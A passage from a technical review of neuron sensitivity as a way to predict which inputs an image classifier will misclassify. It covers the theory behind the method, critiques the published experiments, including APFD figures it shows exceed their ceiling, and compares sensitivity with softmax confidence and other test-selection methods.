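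The neuron shares that Jin and colleagues calculate escape this argument, but only because they use the correct labels.

A network with its labels swapped is unlikely to be used in practice, since training on correct labels makes an error rate of 95% very unlikely on similar images. But a sensitivity measurement doesn't contain information about how the network was trained. That information also becomes a less reliable guide to error when the new images differ from the training images, which is when a tester most needs a label-free estimate.

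*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result. Even if we know the original labelled data and the new unlabelled data perfectly, we can't determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data without assumptions about how the data has changed. Those assumptions must be strong enough to determine how the new labels depend on the inputs. The paper illustrates this with two common assumptions that imply different error rates for the same unlabelled data.

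A network can have the same sensitivity scores but different error rates, as a medical example shows. Suppose a scan either shows a spot or doesn't, and a network predicts illness whenever there is a spot. At the first hospital, half the patients are ill. All of the ill patients have spots, and so do 20% of the healthy ones, so the error rate is 10%. At a second hospital, 36% of scans show a spot. If five in six patients with a spot are ill and all those without one are healthy, as at the first hospital, the error rate is 6%. If instead spots are as common among ill and healthy patients as at the first hospital, but only 20% of patients are ill, 36% of scans still show a spot but the error rate is 16%. The scans are identical in both scenarios, so every sensitivity score is too.

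Garg and colleagues prove that no label-free estimator can work on every kind of changed data. However, the one they built from the network's confidence worked well on many kinds.

### The assumption that fills the gap

Sensitivity should track error if small changes to an input don't change its true class and the network's errors cluster near its decision boundary, where the top two classes tie.

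If a slight blur leaves every image's true class unchanged, then whenever it changes the network's prediction, at least one of the two predictions must be wrong. The share of images whose prediction changes therefore can't exceed the error rate on the original images plus the error rate on the blurred ones. If blurring changes 6% of predictions, and the network makes no more errors on the blurred images than on the originals, the error rate on the originals is at least 3%. There is no matching upper limit, because the network can make the same mistake on both versions. When the prediction changes, we can't tell which version the network got wrong.

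There is good evidence that the classes in image benchmarks are stable under small pixel changes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched four datasets for the most similar pairs of images from different classes, measuring distance as the largest difference at any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest pair of training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, differed by 0.212, whereas published attacks typically change each pixel by at most 0.031. For handwritten digits, the figures were 0.737 and 0.1. The smallest distance was 0.094, in the house-number photographs of SVHN, compared with a typical attack limit of 0.031. That distance was measured after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images. *OCCAM* (2024) reports similar separation in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, including when distance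 is measured between the features that trained networks extract.

This evidence doesn't cover the benign transformations in the sensitivity literature. Shifting a handwritten digit by one pixel can turn a white pixel black, which is a larger change than the 0.737 that separates some digits of different classes. For these transformations, the tester has to judge whether the label stays the same. Rotating a 6 slightly usually preserves its label, but a half turn makes it a 9.

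Other tasks lack this stability. Novak and colleagues caution against extending their results to problems such as weather forecasting, where it may not be reasonable to assume that the true function is robust. Parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, is an extreme case. Changing any single bit changes the correct answer, so a perfect network must be as sensitive as possible. If we flip each of 101 random bits with a probability of 1%, the parity changes about 43% of the time, while a majority vote over the same bits changes only about 5% of the time. A network that was equally stable on both tasks would often be wrong about parity.

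An accurate network can be unstable even when the true classes are stable. Yang and colleagues prove that if the classes are far enough apart, comparing an image's distances to them gives a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and stable. But training may not find it. According to *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), for any amount of training data there are tasks on which an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a perfectly robust one exists, but no learning algorithm can find one that is both accurate and robust. On average over these tasks, accuracy under small worst-case perturbations stays below 51%, because the network can rely on an informative feature that a small perturbation can erase. Such a network makes few errors on ordinary inputs but is sensitive on nearly half of them or more.

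Whether errors cluster near the network's boundary depends on where the true boundary lies. The one-pixel network from the previous section predicts "bright" above a brightness of 0.433. If people call a pixel bright above 0.45, the network's errors all lie between 0.433 and 0.45, very close to its own boundary, so sensitivity can be used to detect them. If the true boundary is instead 0.8, the errors extend from 0.433 to 0.8. The network then wrongly predicts "bright" at 0.75 with a margin of 1.9, while it correctly predicts "dark" at 0.43 with a margin of only 0.02. Sensitivity measures closeness to the network's boundary, so it works as an error detector only if that boundary is close to the true one.

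In practice, errors tend to be near the network's boundary. Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to estimate images' distances from the boundary for classifiers of digits and of clothing, and found that misclassified images were on average much closer to it than correctly classified ones. This held for training and test images, and for networks trained with or without adversarial examples. They explain this by saying that training penalises mistakes and therefore moves the boundary towards misclassified images. That is plausible for training images, but test images have no effect on the boundary during training, so for them the explanation also requires the network's test errors to resemble its training errors.

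Some images are also hard because they are close to the true boundary. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) examines this in an artificial task, deciding whether a curve crosses itself, where the distance to the true boundary can be estimated. About 53% of misclassified curves lay within a small fixed distance of the boundary, compared with 6% of ordinary curves. Many of the missed crossings were also hard to see.

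The link between distance and error can reverse across stages of training. When Mickisch and colleagues followed a network through standard training, the average distance from images to the boundary fell after the first pass through the data, while accuracy rose. Within each stage, misclassified images were still closer to the boundary than the rest.

### The Jacobian norm of a confident error

An appendix by Novak and colleagues relates sensitivity to the probability that a network gives to the true class, and the two-class version shows exactly where the trouble lies. Let *s* be the probability of the true class, with logit *z*₁, and 1 − *s* the probability of the other, with logit *z*₂. Softmax gives *s* = 1/(1 + e^(*z*₂ − *z*₁)). Differentiating with respect to the input gives

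$$\nabla s=s(1-s)\,(\nabla z_1-\nabla z_2)$$

The other probability has the same gradient with the opposite sign. The Jacobian norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared derivatives, so

$$\lVert J\rVert=\sqrt{2}\;s(1-s)\,\lVert\nabla z_1-\nabla z_2\rVert$$

This is exact. To simplify it, Novak and colleagues assume that the gradients of the logits have about the same length for every class and every input. Their derivation also leaves out the products between different logits' gradients, which amounts to treating those gradients as perpendicular. If *M* is the typical squared length, the difference between the two gradients then has length √(2*M*), and

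$$\lVert J\rVert\approx\sqrt{M}\cdot 2s(1-s)$$

In units of √*M*, the norm is 0.0198 when *s* is 0.99, rises to 0.5 when *s* is 0.5, and falls back to 0.0198 when *s* is 0.01. The network is therefore equally sensitive whether it gives 99% to the right class or the wrong one. Tolerance is also the same in both cases, because the margin is about 4.6 in each, so the activation of any given neuron in the last hidden layer must change by the same amount to reverse the prediction. Confident errors are one reason some misclassified images have such low Jacobian norms.

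Leaving out the products doesn't affect the symmetry, because the two-class formula contains only the difference between the gradients. The symmetry does depend on this difference having a similar length at correctly and incorrectly classified inputs. If it were ten times longer at confident errors, their Jacobian norm would be 0.198 and they would stand out. Novak and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing out that gradient lengths plausibly tend towards a constant in infinitely wide networks with fully Bayesian training. Ordinary trained networks meet neither condition, so the lengths may vary. In a two-class task, the Jacobian norm can contain information about errors beyond softmax confidence only through this variation, because the factor *s*(1 − *s*) depends only on confidence.

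With more classes, the probability of the true class no longer determines the norm, even approximately. Novak and colleagues derive a formula for *n* classes by spreading the remaining probability evenly over the wrong ones. With ten classes and *s* = 0.01, it gives 0.31, almost as much as the 0.32 at *s* = 0.5. The value is high because the network is very unsure, giving each of the nine wrong classes a probability of 11%. If one wrong class receives the whole 99%, the same approximations again give 0.0198, so a confident error still has low sensitivity. High sensitivity in this formula indicates that the probability is divided among classes, whether or not the leading class is correct.

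Sensitivity can track error even though it gives the same value to confident errors and confident correct answers, because confident errors can be much rarer. Suppose the network is calibrated, so that, for example, its predictions with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. Among two-class inputs with a sensitivity norm of 0.0198, one in a hundred is then an error, while among those with a norm of 0.5, half are. Sorting the inputs by sensitivity therefore gives groups with very different error rates, even though the one error in the low-sensitivity group has the same sensitivity as the 99 correct answers. If the network is overconfident, that group contains more errors, but the sensitivity scores don't show it.

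### Noise sensitivity in random networks

A separate branch of theory concerns the sensitivity of untrained networks. In *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist (2023) study networks with random weights, in which every input, activation and output is either −1 or 1. They flip a small random share of the input bits and check whether the output changes. A family of networks is noise sensitive if, for any fixed share of flipped bits, however small, the outputs before and after the flips become uncorrelated as the number of input bits grows. It is noise stable if flipping a small enough share of the bits keeps the chance of a changed output negligible at every input size.

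The central calculation follows the disturbance through one layer at a time. If a share *v* of the values entering a neuron has flipped, the neuron's own output flips with probability

$$g(v)=\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}$$

For small *v*, this is much larger than *v*. In a wide network, if 1% of the input bits flip, about 6% of the neurons differ in the first layer, 16% in the second, 26% in the third and 34% in the fourth. The share approaches 50%, the level expected for two random sets of activations. This is why Jonasson and colleagues find that networks are noise sensitive if their depth grows with their width and noise stable if it stays below a fixed limit.

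Stability also depends on other details of the design. Deep networks become stable when the weights into different neurons of a layer are correlated strongly enough. A convolutional network in which each neuron takes a majority vote over a window of the layer below is stable if neighbouring windows are one step apart and noise sensitive if they are two or more steps apart. The type of neuron may also matter, as *Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (2025) reports stability for random networks whose neurons send pulses over time.

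Jonasson (2026), in *Annealed correlation and quenched noise sensitivity in biased deep neural networks*, added random biases to the original model. The networks are still noise sensitive over a very wide range of depths, but each one now tends to favour one of the two outputs. If the biases vary as much as the weighted sums they are added to, two different inputs receive different outputs about 21% of the time instead of 50%. In the limit of wide networks, this figure is the same whether the inputs differ in one bit or in half their bits. The agreement between outputs comes entirely from each network's tendency to favour one output, not from similarity between the inputs.

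These theorems show that architecture alone can make a network extremely sensitive. They are not evidence for or against a link with error, because the networks have not been fitted to any data. In these models, sensitivity and expected error are unrelated. Reversing the sign of the final neuron's weights and bias flips every prediction but leaves the sensitivity unchanged. The reversed network is exactly as likely as the original, so the expected error rate on any two-class task is 50% for both the stable shallow networks and the noise-sensitive deep ones.

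## Predicting which inputs will be misclassified

The neuron sensitivity score of Huang and colleagues does not depend on the margin or the outgoing weights, so the theory does not guarantee that it identifies a network's errors. Their experiments are the most direct evidence that it often does. They introduced the method in a preprint, *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2023), and published an extended journal version in 2024. Across eight combinations of dataset and network, the 20% of images with the highest scores contained 35% to 54% of the errors, whereas a random 20% would contain about 20%.

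### How the ranking works

The method needs a trained network and a collection of unlabelled images. It starts by choosing which neurons to measure. It takes a random tenth of the images, applies a randomly chosen benign transformation to each, and runs the network on both versions. For each neuron, it adds up the changes in activation across these images, and keeps the 10% of neurons with the highest totals.

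It then transforms every image in the collection, again picking the transformation at random, and calculates the score as in the earlier six-input example, using only the chosen neurons. The tester labels as many of the highest-scoring images as the budget allows.

A neuron here is a single number in a feature map. In the main experiments, the neurons come from the end of the encoder, the part of the network that extracts features before the final classification. In ResNet-20, one of the networks tested, the last encoder layer has 4,096 neurons, so the score adds up about 410 changes. (The neuron counts that Huang and colleagues give for whole networks are less reliable. Their figure for LeNet-5, 44,426, is the number of weights and biases in the standard version of that network.)

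A tenth of the images is enough to choose the neurons. When the researchers repeated the selection five times, the lists of neurons agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Measuring fewer neurons also saves time. For the smallest network, choosing the neurons and scoring the images took 42 seconds, compared with 383 seconds using every neuron.

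A simpler ranking, which needs only one run per image, found fewer errors than random selection. It ordered images by the Gini index of the network's internal activations, a measure of how evenly a set of values is spread. Among the top 5% of handwritten digits under this ranking, LeNet-1 misclassified 18.6% and LeNet-5 misclassified 15.0%, compared with 21.3% and 18.8% of randomly selected digits.

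### The eight settings

Huang and colleagues tested two networks on each of four standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They chose from the small convolutional networks LeNet-1 and LeNet-5 and the deeper ResNet-20 and VGG-16.

They did not run the method on the original test images. They altered every test image with one randomly chosen transformation, kept its label, and treated the results as the unlabelled collection. There were seven transformations:

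- shifting the image by 5% to 15%
- rotating it by 5 to 25 degrees
- rescaling it to between 80% and 120% of its size
- shearing (slanting) it by 15 to 30 degrees
- changing the contrast
- changing the brightness
- blurring it

The networks' error rates on the altered images ranged from 15.9% to 31.3%. The researchers then transformed the altered images again, using the same seven transformations, to calculate the scores.

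### Correlations over ten groups

For each setting, Huang and colleagues sorted the images into ten groups by score and calculated the network's accuracy on each group. The Pearson correlation between score and accuracy ranged from −0.921 to −0.993, and the Spearman correlation from −0.927 to −1.000. In five of the eight settings the Spearman correlation was −1.000, so accuracy fell at every step from the least sensitive group to the most sensitive.

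These correlations are over ten group averages, so they can be far stronger than the correlation over individual images. If a group has 1,000 images and a true error rate of about 20%, chance typically moves its observed error rate by only 1.3 percentage points. Neighbouring groups whose true error rates differ by four or five points will therefore almost always appear in the right order, even though the network classifies most images in both groups correctly.

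We can estimate the correlation over individual images, which the paper does not report, from its fault detection rates. On MNIST with LeNet-1, 53.3% of the most sensitive fifth of the images are misclassified, compared with 21.3% of all images. The correlation between being in that fifth and being misclassified is 0.39. The correlation across the ten groups is 0.993 (with the sign reversed, because the paper correlates the score with accuracy). In the other settings, the correlation over images is between 0.24 and 0.41.

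The group correlations don't show where the score works best. MNIST with LeNet-5 has the weakest group correlation of the eight (Spearman −0.927) but the strongest correlation over images, 0.41. Fashion-MNIST with LeNet-1 and CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20 both have a group correlation of −1.000, but their correlations over images are 0.28.

Similar caution applies to *Themis* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a related testing tool that adjusts the noise on an image to maximize the total change in activation. It counts a "fault" whenever the predictions for the noisy and clean images differ, even if the clean prediction was wrong. For ten networks and four kinds of perturbation, the paper reports correlations of 0.70 to 0.95 between the number of faults and the network's error rate on the noisy images.

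Each of those 40 correlations has five data points, one for each strength of noise. Stronger noise usually changes more predictions and causes more errors, so we would expect a positive correlation even if sensitivity contained no information about which images the network gets wrong. With only five points, a single correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only four of the 40 do. All 40 are strongly positive, which is still unlikely to be chance, but noise strength is enough to explain it.

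### How many errors the top fifth contains

The fault detection rates in the journal version are much more informative than the correlations. The table below shows the rates that Huang and colleagues report for the most sensitive fifth of inputs and for randomly selected inputs. The rate for random selection gives the overall error rate. The last three columns are calculated from those rates.

| Dataset and network | Error rate, all images | Error rate, top fifth | Error rate, other images | Share of errors in top fifth | Highest possible share |
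|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 21.3% | 53.3% | 13% | 50% | 94% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 18.7% | 50.8% | 11% | 54% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-1 | 31.3% | 57.3% | 25% | 37% | 64% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-20 | 26.2% | 62.0% | 17% | 47% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 30.8% | 60.7% | 23% | 39% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 28.9% | 54.1% | 23% | 37% | 69% |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 28.9% | 51.1% | 23% | 35% | 69% |
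| SVHN, VGG-16 | 15.9% | 43.3% | 9% | 54% | 100% |

LeNet-1 misclassifies about 2,130 of 10,000 MNIST images. The 2,000 images with the highest sensitivity scores include about 1,066 of these errors, whereas 2,000 random images would include about 426. Labelling them therefore reveals two and a half times as many errors as labelling the same number of random images, but the other half of the errors are among the 8,000 images with lower scores.

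Some of those misses are unavoidable. If a network misclassifies more than 20% of the images, a fifth of the images can't include all the errors. With LeNet-1, even a perfect ranking would put only 94% of the errors in that fifth on MNIST and 64% on Fashion-MNIST. The score falls well short of these limits in every setting.

The score does better at the very top of the ranking, at least in some settings. On MNIST with LeNet-1, 81.8% of the top-ranked 5% of images are misclassified. Subtracting the cumulative figures gives a rate of about 59% for the next 5% and between 33% and 39% for each of the two 5% bands after that. On SVHN with LeNet-5, the four rates are 53%, 52%, 49% and 50%, so the score separates the top fifth of images from the rest but barely distinguishes among the images within it.

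If the remaining 80% of the images were ranked at random, the AUROC would be about 0.70 on MNIST with LeNet-1 and 0.61 on SVHN with LeNet-5. These are rough lower limits, and the true values are probably higher, because the group correlations indicate that the score still separates images to some extent further down the ranking.

These results support using the score to search for errors, for example to collect difficult images for retraining. Treating low-scoring images as safe would miss many errors, because between 9% and 25% of the images outside the top fifth are misclassified. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, removing the top fifth would only reduce the error rate from 28.9% to 23%. The labelled selection alone would also give a misleading estimate of the overall error rate, for example 53.3% instead of 21.3% on MNIST with LeNet-1.

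A tester may also want to find different kinds of errors. With ten classes, there are 90 ways to confuse one class with another. Huang and colleagues scored each ranking, as a percentage, on how quickly it found examples of these confusions as the selection grew to 20% of the images. On MNIST with LeNet-5, sensitivity scored 91.55%, compared with 65.37% for random selection. On Fashion-MNIST with ResNet-20, the two scores were almost the same, at 72.06% and 71.59%. The most sensitive fifth of those images still contained more than twice as many errors as a random fifth, so most of the extra errors must have been further examples of the same confusions.

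### The APFD figures exceed their ceiling

The journal version also reports the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD, which measures how early a ranking finds errors. If there are *n* images and *m* errors, and *T_i* is the position of error *i* in the ranking, then

$$\text{APFD}=1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}T_i}{nm}+\frac{1}{2n}$$

A random ranking scores about 50%. A perfect ranking puts the errors in positions 1 to *m*, so the positions add up to *m*(*m* + 1)/2 and the formula reduces to

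$$\text{APFD}_{\max}=1-\frac{m}{2n}$$

The highest possible APFD is therefore one minus half the error rate. On MNIST, where LeNet-1 misclassifies 21.3% of the images, the maximum is 89.4%. Huang and colleagues report an APFD of 99.18%, which would require an error rate of 1.6% or less.

The share of errors in the top fifth gives a stricter limit. Half of LeNet-1's errors on MNIST are outside the top fifth, so they can't appear before position 2,001 of 10,000. Even with the best possible ranking otherwise, the APFD can't be higher than about 85%.

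| Dataset and network | Reported APFD | Limit from error rate | Limit from errors in top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 99.18% | 89.4% | 85% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 98.84% | 90.7% | 86% |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-1 | 87.15% | 84.4% | 79% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-20 | 86.42% | 86.9% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 85.95% | 84.6% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 99.87% | 85.6% | 80% |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 96.24% | 85.6% | 79% |
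| SVHN, VGG-16 | 89.06% | 92.1% | 87% |

Six of the eight figures exceed the limit set by the error rate, and all eight exceed the stricter limit. With the networks' lower error rates on the unaltered test images, four of the figures would still be too high.

Another possible explanation is that the researchers counted each kind of confusion once, instead of every misclassified image. With 90 kinds and 10,000 images, the limit would rise to about 99.5%. But a random ranking would then find examples of most kinds early and score far above 50%, while the reported scores for random selection are between 47% and 53%. The figure of 99.87% would also still be too high if all 90 kinds occurred. Several rival scores in the same comparison exceed the limit too, so the problem affected more than sensitivity.

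*Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that makes such a mistake easier to notice. The measure is the area under the curve of errors found, divided by the area for a perfect ranking, so the best possible result is 1. On this scale, an APFD of 99.18% on MNIST with LeNet-1 would be about 1.11, which is above the maximum.

The fault detection rates don't have this problem. They are simple counts, and the error rates they imply are possible in every part of the ranking. The APFD figures should not be counted as evidence that sensitivity finds nearly all errors early.

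### Layers and neurons

The score's success depends heavily on which layer it is measured in. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, Huang and colleagues found that selecting the most sensitive fifth of inputs by the first encoder layer gave a fault detection rate of 30.25%, barely better than the 28.9% from random selection. The second layer gave 33.60%, the second-to-last 40.00% and the last 54.85%. These figures use the top 20% of each layer's neurons, according to the preprint. The pattern was similar for the other deep networks, but the layer made little difference in the small LeNets. On MNIST with LeNet-1, the first layer gave 56.65% and the last 60.05%.

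The researchers attribute this to deeper layers representing the content of the whole image, while early layers respond to local detail. That fits how these transformations work, since shifting any photograph moves its edges and so changes the early feature maps a great deal, whether or not the network recognises the object. A change that is still present at the end of the encoder is more likely to affect the logits.

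The final classification layer had a lower fault detection rate than the last encoder layer in seven of the eight settings. For CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, the final layer's rate was 48.92%. The exception was SVHN with VGG-16, where the final layer's rate was 53.75% and the last encoder layer's was 45.76%. Finding the best layer for a new network would require labelled images, but the last encoder layer looks like a reasonable default.

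The number of neurons matters much less. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, the rate was 52.9% using only the most sensitive 1% of neurons at the end of the encoder and 55.1% using all of them. The difference was larger on Fashion-MNIST with ResNet-20, where the rate was 54.5% with 1% of the neurons and 66.0% with all of them. Across the eight settings, using 1% of the neurons gave between 71% and 92% of the improvement over random selection that came from using all of them.

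Using more neurons usually raised the fault detection rate, but not always. On Fashion-MNIST with LeNet-1, the rate was 61.2% with the most sensitive 20% of neurons and 58.3% with all of them. Choosing sensitive neurons is therefore mainly a way to save computing time, though it usually finds slightly fewer errors. The experiment didn't compare sensitive neurons with the same number of randomly chosen ones, so it doesn't show that sensitive neurons work better. If the neurons in a layer respond to much the same features, a random 1% might work nearly as well as the most sensitive 1%.

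### The choice of transformation

The choice of transformation appears to matter a great deal, but the evidence has a flaw. In the journal version, Huang and colleagues test each transformation on CIFAR-10 by using it to score every image. With 5% of the images selected, the fault detection rate for ResNet-20 ranged from 44.8% (rotation) to 81.4% (blur). For VGG-16, it ranged from 62.5% (brightness) to 79.0% (shift), and blur gave only 66.8%. They conclude that the best transformation depends on the dataset and the network.

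The preprint contains the same 28 values for ResNet-20 (seven transformations at four selection sizes), but there Huang and colleagues present them as results for seven separate collections of images, each altered with a single transformation, and also give the error rate in each collection. The two descriptions are of different experiments, which are very unlikely to produce results identical to the last digit.

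Blur gave the highest fault detection rate, 81.4%, but if the preprint's description is correct, it also gave the smallest improvement over random selection. On that description, the network misclassified 66.3% of all the blurred images, so selecting by sensitivity improved on random selection by a factor of only 1.2. For shifted images, the detection rate was 52.0% and the error rate 14.8%, a factor of 3.5. The seven error rates average 30.2%, close to the 28.9% for the collection with all the transformations mixed together, as we would expect if the description is correct. The figures for VGG-16 can't be used to check this, because they appear only in the journal version, without separate error rates.

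Changing the transformation only in the step that chooses the neurons had a smaller effect on ResNet-20. The fault detection rate at a 5% selection stayed between 69.8% and 76.0%. For VGG-16, the rate varied more, from 61.8% to 75.9%.

The standard version of the method also adds noise to the ranking by drawing one random transformation for each image. One image may be rotated by 5 degrees and another by 25, and their scores will differ even if the network is equally likely to misclassify both. Huang and colleagues repeated each experiment five times and averaged the results, but the ranking within each repetition is still just as noisy. Averaging each image's score over several transformations would reduce this noise, but it would require running the network more times.

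The raw sum also tends to be larger for images that produce strong activations. In a ReLU network without biases, tripling every pixel value triples every activation and leaves the predicted class unchanged. The same blur then changes the activations three times as much, so the score triples too. The experiments multiplied contrast by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, so two versions of the same photograph could differ threefold in contrast. Biases and normalisation layers weaken this effect in real networks, but the effect may still make the score a worse predictor of misclassification than it could be.

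### Under-trained networks

Huang and colleagues stopped training their networks early because, they explain, well-trained networks make too few mistakes on these datasets for a meaningful comparison, and very strong transformations could destroy the information needed to recognise the image. Their LeNet-1 classifies 89.50% of the original MNIST test images correctly, compared with 98.87% for the LeNet-1 that Liu and colleagues trained, so its error rate is about nine times as high.

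Their retraining experiment also suggests that the networks were undertrained. They added selected images to the training set and trained for 40 more passes through the data. On MNIST with LeNet-1, accuracy rose by 9.01 percentage points when they added the most sensitive 5% of images and by 7.09 points when they added a random 5%. A random 5% is only about 500 images, compared with the 60,000 already in the training set, so most of the improvement probably came from the additional training. The choice of images made more difference on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, where accuracy rose by 4.62 points with the most sensitive images and 2.35 points with random ones.

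High error rates make high fault detection rates easier to achieve. Suppose the score separated errors from correct answers just as well on a network that misclassifies 1.13% of its images, like the well-trained LeNet-1. Labelling the top 5% would then give a fault detection rate of about 8%, not 81.8%. That is seven times the rate for random selection, but the tester would have to label about 13 images to find each error. Even a perfect ranking could reach only 22.6%, because the selection would contain more images than there are errors.

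These experiments can't show whether the score would separate them equally well. The mistakes that remain after full training may differ from those of a half-trained network, for instance because more of them come from ambiguous images or wrong labels. Some indirect evidence suggests that perturbation still provides useful information. Liu and colleagues tested EffiMAP, an existing method that perturbs both the input and the model and ranks images by how much the prediction changes. It beat random selection in all ten of their image settings, scoring 0.75 to 0.89 on their scale, compared with 0.51 to 0.65 for random selection. But EffiMAP measures changes in the prediction, not in internal neurons.

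### Errors made by the same transformations

Altering the images caused many of the errors in these experiments. LeNet-1 misclassified 10.5% of the original MNIST images and 21.3% of the altered ones, so at least half of its errors on the altered images were on images it had classified correctly before the alteration. Across the eight settings, this minimum share ranges from 33% to 56%.

The score then measures how strongly the network reacts to another transformation from the same set of seven, which makes the test favourable to sensitivity. If a network handles rotated digits badly, rotation will cause many of its errors, and rotating those images further is likely to produce a large response. A deployed network also makes mistakes for other reasons, such as an unusual object or a misleading background, and its response to a slight rotation may reveal much less about those.

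In the preprint, Huang and colleagues acknowledged that they could not guarantee their altered images resembled real unseen inputs, and they left experiments on real inputs to future work. The journal version added more rival methods to the comparison but kept the same four datasets and the same kind of altered images. Each dataset has only ten classes, and its images are small, at most 32 by 32 pixels.

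Such limits are common in this field. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 26 papers on choosing test inputs, of which 23 used image data and only two tested naturally occurring changes in the data. It also compared 15 selection methods on images, text and Android apps, but neuron sensitivity was not one of them. Liu and colleagues cite the work on neuron sensitivity but did not test the method either.

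## Sensitivity against softmax confidence and other failure predictors

A softmax classifier produces a confidence score with every prediction. Neuron sensitivity requires a second run on an altered image and access to the network's activations, so it is worth using only if it detects errors that confidence misses. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, sensitivity usually detected more errors than confidence did, but confidence detected far more in an independent test on other networks.

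### The rival scores

The cheapest rivals use only the class probabilities. Softmax confidence puts the images with the lowest confidence first. DeepGini, a method from 2020, uses all the probabilities:

$$\text{Gini}=1-\sum_k p_k^2$$

In the earlier example of a 7 classified with 65% confidence, the Gini score is 0.52. Raising the confidence to 83% lowers the score to 0.29. With two classes the score is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which ranks images in exactly the same order as low confidence does.

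Monte Carlo dropout repeats the prediction many times, each time setting randomly chosen activations to zero. *Toward Efficient Testing of Graph Neural Networks via Test Input Prioritization* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages the outputs and calculates the entropy of the average, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. PRIMA, a mutation-based method, makes altered copies of both the input and the network, and prioritises inputs whose predictions differ among the copies.

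Surprise adequacy measures how unusual an image's activations are compared with those of the training images. One version divides the distance to the nearest training image of the same class by the distance from that training image to the nearest one of another class. Neuron coverage counts the neurons, or the parts of each neuron's range, that the test inputs activate.

### The original comparison

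Huang and colleagues compared sensitivity with ten other methods and random selection in their eight settings, at selection sizes of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. Sensitivity had the highest fault detection rate in 28 of the 32 comparisons. The table shows results for the 5% and 20% selections. ATS (adaptive test selection) also tries to select diverse errors.

| Dataset and network | Sensitivity, top 5% | Best rival, top 5% | Sensitivity, top 20% | Best rival, top 20% |
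|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 81.8% | 64.7% (PRIMA) | 53.3% | 45.8% (dropout) |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 81.8% | 60.2% (ATS) | 50.8% | 42.3% (DeepGini) |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-1 | 70.2% | 58.2% (softmax) | 57.3% | 42.9% (softmax) |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-20 | 89.4% | 70.3% (softmax) | 62.0% | 50.7% (softmax) |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 68.6% | 62.5% (softmax) | 60.7% | 49.2% (dropout) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 71.4% | 60.8% (softmax) | 54.1% | 44.1% (PRIMA) |
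| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 52.7% | 60.1% (PRIMA) | 51.1% | 43.7% (PRIMA) |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 77.3% | 59.7% (softmax) | 43.3% | 52.1% (softmax) |

All four losses were on SVHN. With LeNet-5, PRIMA was ahead at 5% and at 10%, where its lead was about one point. With VGG-16, softmax confidence was ahead at 15% and 20%.

Huang and colleagues argue that sensitivity does better because uncertainty-based scores miss confident errors, which internal neurons can reveal. That is plausible, but they don't report how confident the network was about the extra errors detected using sensitivity.

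Some of the results for the other predictors look wrong. Softmax confidence and DeepGini are calculated from the same probabilities and normally rank images almost identically. Yet in the top 20% of SVHN images with VGG-16, softmax confidence had a fault detection rate of 52.1% and DeepGini only 28.9%. In the top 5% of Fashion-MNIST images with ResNet-20, the rates were 70.3% and 55.0%. When Liu and colleagues tested both scores in 14 settings, the results for the first 500 images never differed by more than 0.013 on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1. The odd results in the original comparison make it less certain where sensitivity did better than the other predictors and where it did worse.

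The retraining results raise a similar doubt. On MNIST with LeNet-5, adding the 20% of images that DeepGini ranked highest to the training set reportedly raised accuracy by 8.62 percentage points, compared with 7.47 for sensitivity. The network started at 91.79% on the original test images, so if the gain was measured on those images, the network retrained with DeepGini's selection would have an accuracy above 100%.

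### Running cost

Computing sensitivity took between 42 and 112 seconds per setting, including the time to choose the neurons. DeepGini was faster in every setting. Monte Carlo dropout, which ran the network 200 times per image, took roughly 100 to 1,000 seconds.

In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured running times on newer hardware. Sensitivity took about 5 seconds for 10,000 small images and nearly two minutes for 5,000 full-sized photographs. PRIMA took between 32 and 71 minutes on the small-image datasets. Softmax confidence took a few hundredths of a second, evidently for the ranking alone, since the network has already calculated the probabilities. Even two minutes is far less than the time people need to label hundreds of photographs, so running time matters much less than whether the ranking is better.

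### An independent test

Unlike Liu and colleagues, Li and colleagues ran the sensitivity method. It was one of 22 other methods they compared with their own ranking method, DuFP. They used existing trained networks and the original test images, along with corrupted and attacked versions of those images.

They report APFD, and unlike the figures in the original sensitivity paper, theirs stay below the ceiling for clean images. We can therefore convert them to AUROC. If *e* is the error rate,

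$$\text{AUROC}=1-\frac{1-e/2-\text{APFD}}{1-e}$$

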